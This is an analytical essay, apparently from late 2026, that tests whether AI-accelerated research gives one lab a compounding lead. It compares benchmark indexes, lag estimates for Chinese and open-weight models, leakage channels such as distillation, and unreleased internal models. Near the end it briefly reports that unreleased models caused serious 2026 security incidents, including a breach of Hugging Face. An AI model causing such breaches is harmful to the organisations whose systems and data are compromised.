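If AI has sped up research more at one lab than at its rivals, that lab's models should get further ahead of theirs. To check this, you need an index that scores every lab's models on one scale, a record of which lab led and for how long, and a way to convert gaps in score into months. The conversion matters because a lead in score can grow while the lead in months stays the same.

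### Choosing an index

Most comparisons use one of two indexes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several current tests in its Intelligence Index and swaps in harder tests as models improve. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is so that it can score models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, giving GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, so a score is informative only when compared with another model's. According to the website Globaia, earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the index.

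A lead can seem to change when only the tests have changed. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on September 30, Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the company's index. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, on which Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seemed to fall back even more sharply, with the best of them going from three points behind the leader on the old version to 12 points behind on the new one.

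The new version may be more accurate, since 60% of it relies on private test questions or answers, which labs can't train on. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring all models with one fixed set of tests, because each test is "a product of a particular era". When the best models have nearly mastered a test, their scores are close even if their abilities differ. But we can't tell from the jump from three points to 12 whether the gap grew that month.

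### Converting points into months

Labs release models in steps, so a follower's score rarely matches any earlier model's exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to measure the lag despite this. Counting from the nearest frontier model that scores above the follower makes the lag too short, and counting from the nearest one below makes it too long. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to draw smooth lines through both sets of scores and measure the distance between them.

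For example, Meta's Muse Spark, released on April 8, 2026, scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's data. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 155.3 on February 5, which puts Meta two months behind by the short count. The long count starts from GPT-5.2 Pro, which had reached 154.2 the previous December, and puts Meta almost four months behind. Both counts give the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a month every month until Meta releases a better model.

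### The top American labs

In mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI then moved ahead, but Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) described its lead as narrowing. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported a near tie in January 2026. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Google moved into first place in February, and Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) described a three-way tie in April.

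| Date | First on Artificial Analysis's index | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI's o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 (50) | Claude Opus 4.5 (49), Gemini 3 Pro (48) |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, tied | – |
| October 27, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) |
| October 28, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
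| November 17, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's Carbon first when only selected users had access to it. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI above it. The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 and came third.

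The margins have also stayed small. The best model from another lab was one point behind the leader in January and on both October dates, though points on different versions of the index are not strictly comparable.

Epoch AI's index shows much the same pattern. Between July 2025 and March 2026, first place passed from xAI to OpenAI, which then twice lost it to Google and regained it. GPT-5 kept OpenAI in front for just over three months, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was first for two weeks. Some of these changes came down to a few tenths of a point, and Epoch AI's margins of error are several points wide, so the labs were probably roughly level rather than constantly overtaking one another. Either way, Patel's remark about the podium still held at the end of 2026.

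Which lab is first also depends on what you measure. In early September, Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra two points ahead on Epoch AI's index, with a record score in mathematics but a lower score than Fable 5.1 in software. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, although Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index.

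Coding is worth checking separately because Amodei and Hassabis expect it to feed back into research. Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's coding index in September, and in October its best model was three points ahead of Carbon. Google then closed that gap with Neon, which scored 59, while Anthropic's two strongest public models scored 58 each, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google should have struggled to do this if better coding models gave their owner a fast-growing advantage.

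Google's year also shows the risk of drawing conclusions between releases. Just before Argon, its best model was 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A chart that stopped there would have shown a former leader no longer competing for the lead, but Argon alone closed the whole gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Argon level with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.1 was out by September 3, so by that measure Google was at least four weeks behind Anthropic.

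### The leading group and everyone else

Hassabis said in April 2026 that three or four labs were starting to pull away from the rest. Meta's Muse Spark came out the same month, only two to four months behind the frontier, and by early September a later version was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra in coding. Meta's return shows that a rich latecomer could still join the leading group. It doesn't show that a start-up could do the same, because Meta can afford far more chips than most companies.

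The size of the leaders' advantage also varies with the kind of work. Carbon was first overall on October 28, but models from Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab Moonshot beat it on a test of office work. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on one of version 5's nine tests, and a Meta model had the best score on another.

In late October, it was hard to separate the leading group from the other labs. Google's best public score was 50, eight points behind Anthropic and only four ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three weeks later, Google had reached 61, and Anthropic and OpenAI had also improved their scores. The gap between the third-placed lab and Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown from four points to 15 on the same version of the index.

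This is the best recent evidence for Hassabis's claim, but it covers three weeks in which the three leading labs released new flagship models. Moonshot's next model could close much of the gap, as Argon did for Google. If Moonshot and Meta are still that far behind after their next major releases, the claim will look much stronger.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. RAND had forecast that Chinese models would catch up by the end of 2025, but on Epoch's index they did not. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scored 146.5, and OpenAI's o3 had scored higher seven and a half months earlier.

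Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for open-weight models in 2025, and four months for those released since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking and computer security. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which has the newest figures, Raschka (2026) counted the days until an open-weight model reached a score that a proprietary model had already achieved.

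| Follower | Period | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | To October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, security tasks only | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
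| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

General estimates of the lag for the best open-weight models went from three months to four and back to three. They show no trend, especially since Raschka's method differs from Epoch AI's. Barry's estimate is longer but covers only one field, so it doesn't show that the overall lag grew.

However, the same time lag may now mean a larger gap in points. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by November 11, a further rise of almost 15 points in under seven months. A model four months behind would have been about 4 points behind at the earlier pace and about 9 at the later one. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculated the index in between. But it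 fits the two-lab model, which predicts that when progress speeds up for everyone, the capability lead grows and the time lead stays the same.

### What still leaks

A steady time lead could mean that no advantage is compounding, or that leakage to competitors is cancelling one out. In that case, leads could start to grow once the leaks close. Leakage channels differ in which competitors they help and how fast they are closing.

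**Distillation** mostly helps labs outside the leading group. Anthropic says Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that spares labs from building their own data pipelines, and an article in Chinese state-owned media that called it a "back door" on which the labs' business depends. These reports are strong evidence that distillation is common, but they don't show how many months it saves.

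Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. A lab that trained its model on American models' outputs might well find it easier to copy how they carry out tasks than what they know. A chip shortage could produce the same pattern by limiting the lab to a smaller model, since smaller models tend to store fewer facts.

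Distillation is starting to get harder. A House committee unanimously approved a bill against it, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all condemned it. The labs can also prevent it by keeping a model in-house.

**Staff moves** matter most among American companies, and they show no sign of slowing. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Jeff Dean and several other Google researchers were leaving to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research and to use the system on its own AI first. Google is backing the company and providing computing power, so it may recover some of what it loses. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. People who change jobs can't lawfully take code with them, but they will remember which experiments failed, and that can save a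 new employer months.

**Published papers**, at least those from the top labs, contain less information than they used to. OpenAI no longer publishes the methods behind its best models, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Products still show rivals that an approach works. Hassabis thought open-source developers usually needed about six months to work out the leading labs' ideas, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days suggest that the fastest followers now need less time or have other help.

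**Open weights** give a model's abilities to anyone with enough chips to run it. They do little to close the gap at the top, since the leading labs don't release the weights of their best models. Anthropic noticed in May that Chinese labs also seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. In late October, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, while the best models with available weights scored 32. This channel is narrowing but still open, since some large companies are still starting to release weights, as Amazon did with Ergo.

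**Chips abroad** help Chinese labs do their own research as well as copy other people's. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Smuggling adds to the supply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips had reached China through Malaysia. The US government acted against rented chips in November, but a model released in December would have been mostly trained by then. Any effect on the lag should appear during 2027.

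If Chinese labs stayed close because of distillation and rented chips, their lag should lengthen next year even if automated research gives American labs no special advantage. A longer Chinese lag would therefore be weak evidence of a self-reinforcing lead. Leakage among American labs depends more on people and looks likely to continue.

### Stronger models that labs have not released

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and labs may be holding back better ones. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. This limitation is especially serious for claims about automating AI research, because a lab's researchers work with its internal models. The gap between labs' research tools could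 be much wider than the gap between their products.

The effect on a measured lag is simple to write down:

true lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Kimi K3.1 Pro's measured lag was 93 days. In a hypothetical case where the American lab it caught up with had held its model back for 120 days and Moonshot had held its own back for 30, the true lag would be 183 days, nearly twice as long. If leading labs hold their models for longer and longer while followers release at once, the measured lag can stay flat while the true one grows. OpenAI has told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, so measured lags may come to understate true ones by more.

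The objection is weaker for comparisons among the leading labs. If Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models back for about four months, the public ranking is four months out of date but still shows which was ahead. It misleads only if one of them waits much longer than the other. The sources Mills quotes describe a gap between internal and public models at both companies, but they do not say that either company is far ahead of the other.

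A hidden lead is also hard to disprove, so anyone who relies on one should be able to name something that would reveal it. Outsiders can already observe a few things:

- **How long a lab holds a model back.** OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington about Astra in late July, and outsiders published test results for it on September 3, so at least five weeks passed. Labs could publish the date on which training ended for each model, which would let anyone correct the rankings.
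- **What labs disclose about internal models.** Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered a risk report in which Anthropic described a model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that it did not plan to release.
- **Results that only an internal model could have produced.** An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The useful figure is how long it takes a rival's model to match such a result without having seen it.
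- **The size of the jump when a model comes out.** A lab with a large hidden lead can overtake everyone by an unusual margin whenever it chooses. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend that Epoch AI had drawn from earlier reasoning models, but GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top of the index within weeks.

Security incidents can also reveal internal models. Unreleased models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. But incidents are a poor measure of a lead, because they depend as much on a lab's carelessness as on its models' ability.

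An assessor with access to several labs would be even better. METR has studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic. If it ran the same tests on the best internal models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and published only the gaps between them in months, no lab would have to reveal its methods.

### The 2023 forecast, and how long a real test takes

Anthropic predicted in its 2023 pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Part of this prediction has held up well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the three best models in both January and November 2026, and no newcomer has taken first place overall.

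The claim that nobody could catch up has held up less well. Meta came within a few months of the frontier in 2026, and in December an open-weight model was about three months behind. A three-month lead is not "too far ahead" in calendar time, though it may matter more if progress keeps accelerating. The deck's "subsequent cycles" begin only after the 2025/26 models, so most of the period it describes has not happened yet. If the same three companies still lead in 2028, their money and chips could explain it without automated research.

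No public measure so far shows one lab's lead compounding, but that is far from showing that no lead will, because until recently there was little to detect. If two labs started level and AI made research 1.7 times as fast at one and 1.4 times as fast at the other, the faster lab would be about two and a half months ahead after a year. Google lost and regained more ground than that in 2026, and its investments and release dates had at least as much to do with this as AI speeding up its research. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic uses the period up to October 2025 as its baseline, so the acceleration it found is at most about a year old.

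If a lead were compounding, one lab would eventually stay first on several indexes through two or three major releases by each of its rivals, which did not happen from 2024 to 2026. Its rivals would fall further behind in months as well as in points, even if they had as many chips. If AI does most of the research at all the leading labs by the end of 2027 and they still replace one another at the top every few weeks, that would be strong evidence against the claim that leads compound, since the effect should be large enough to see by then.
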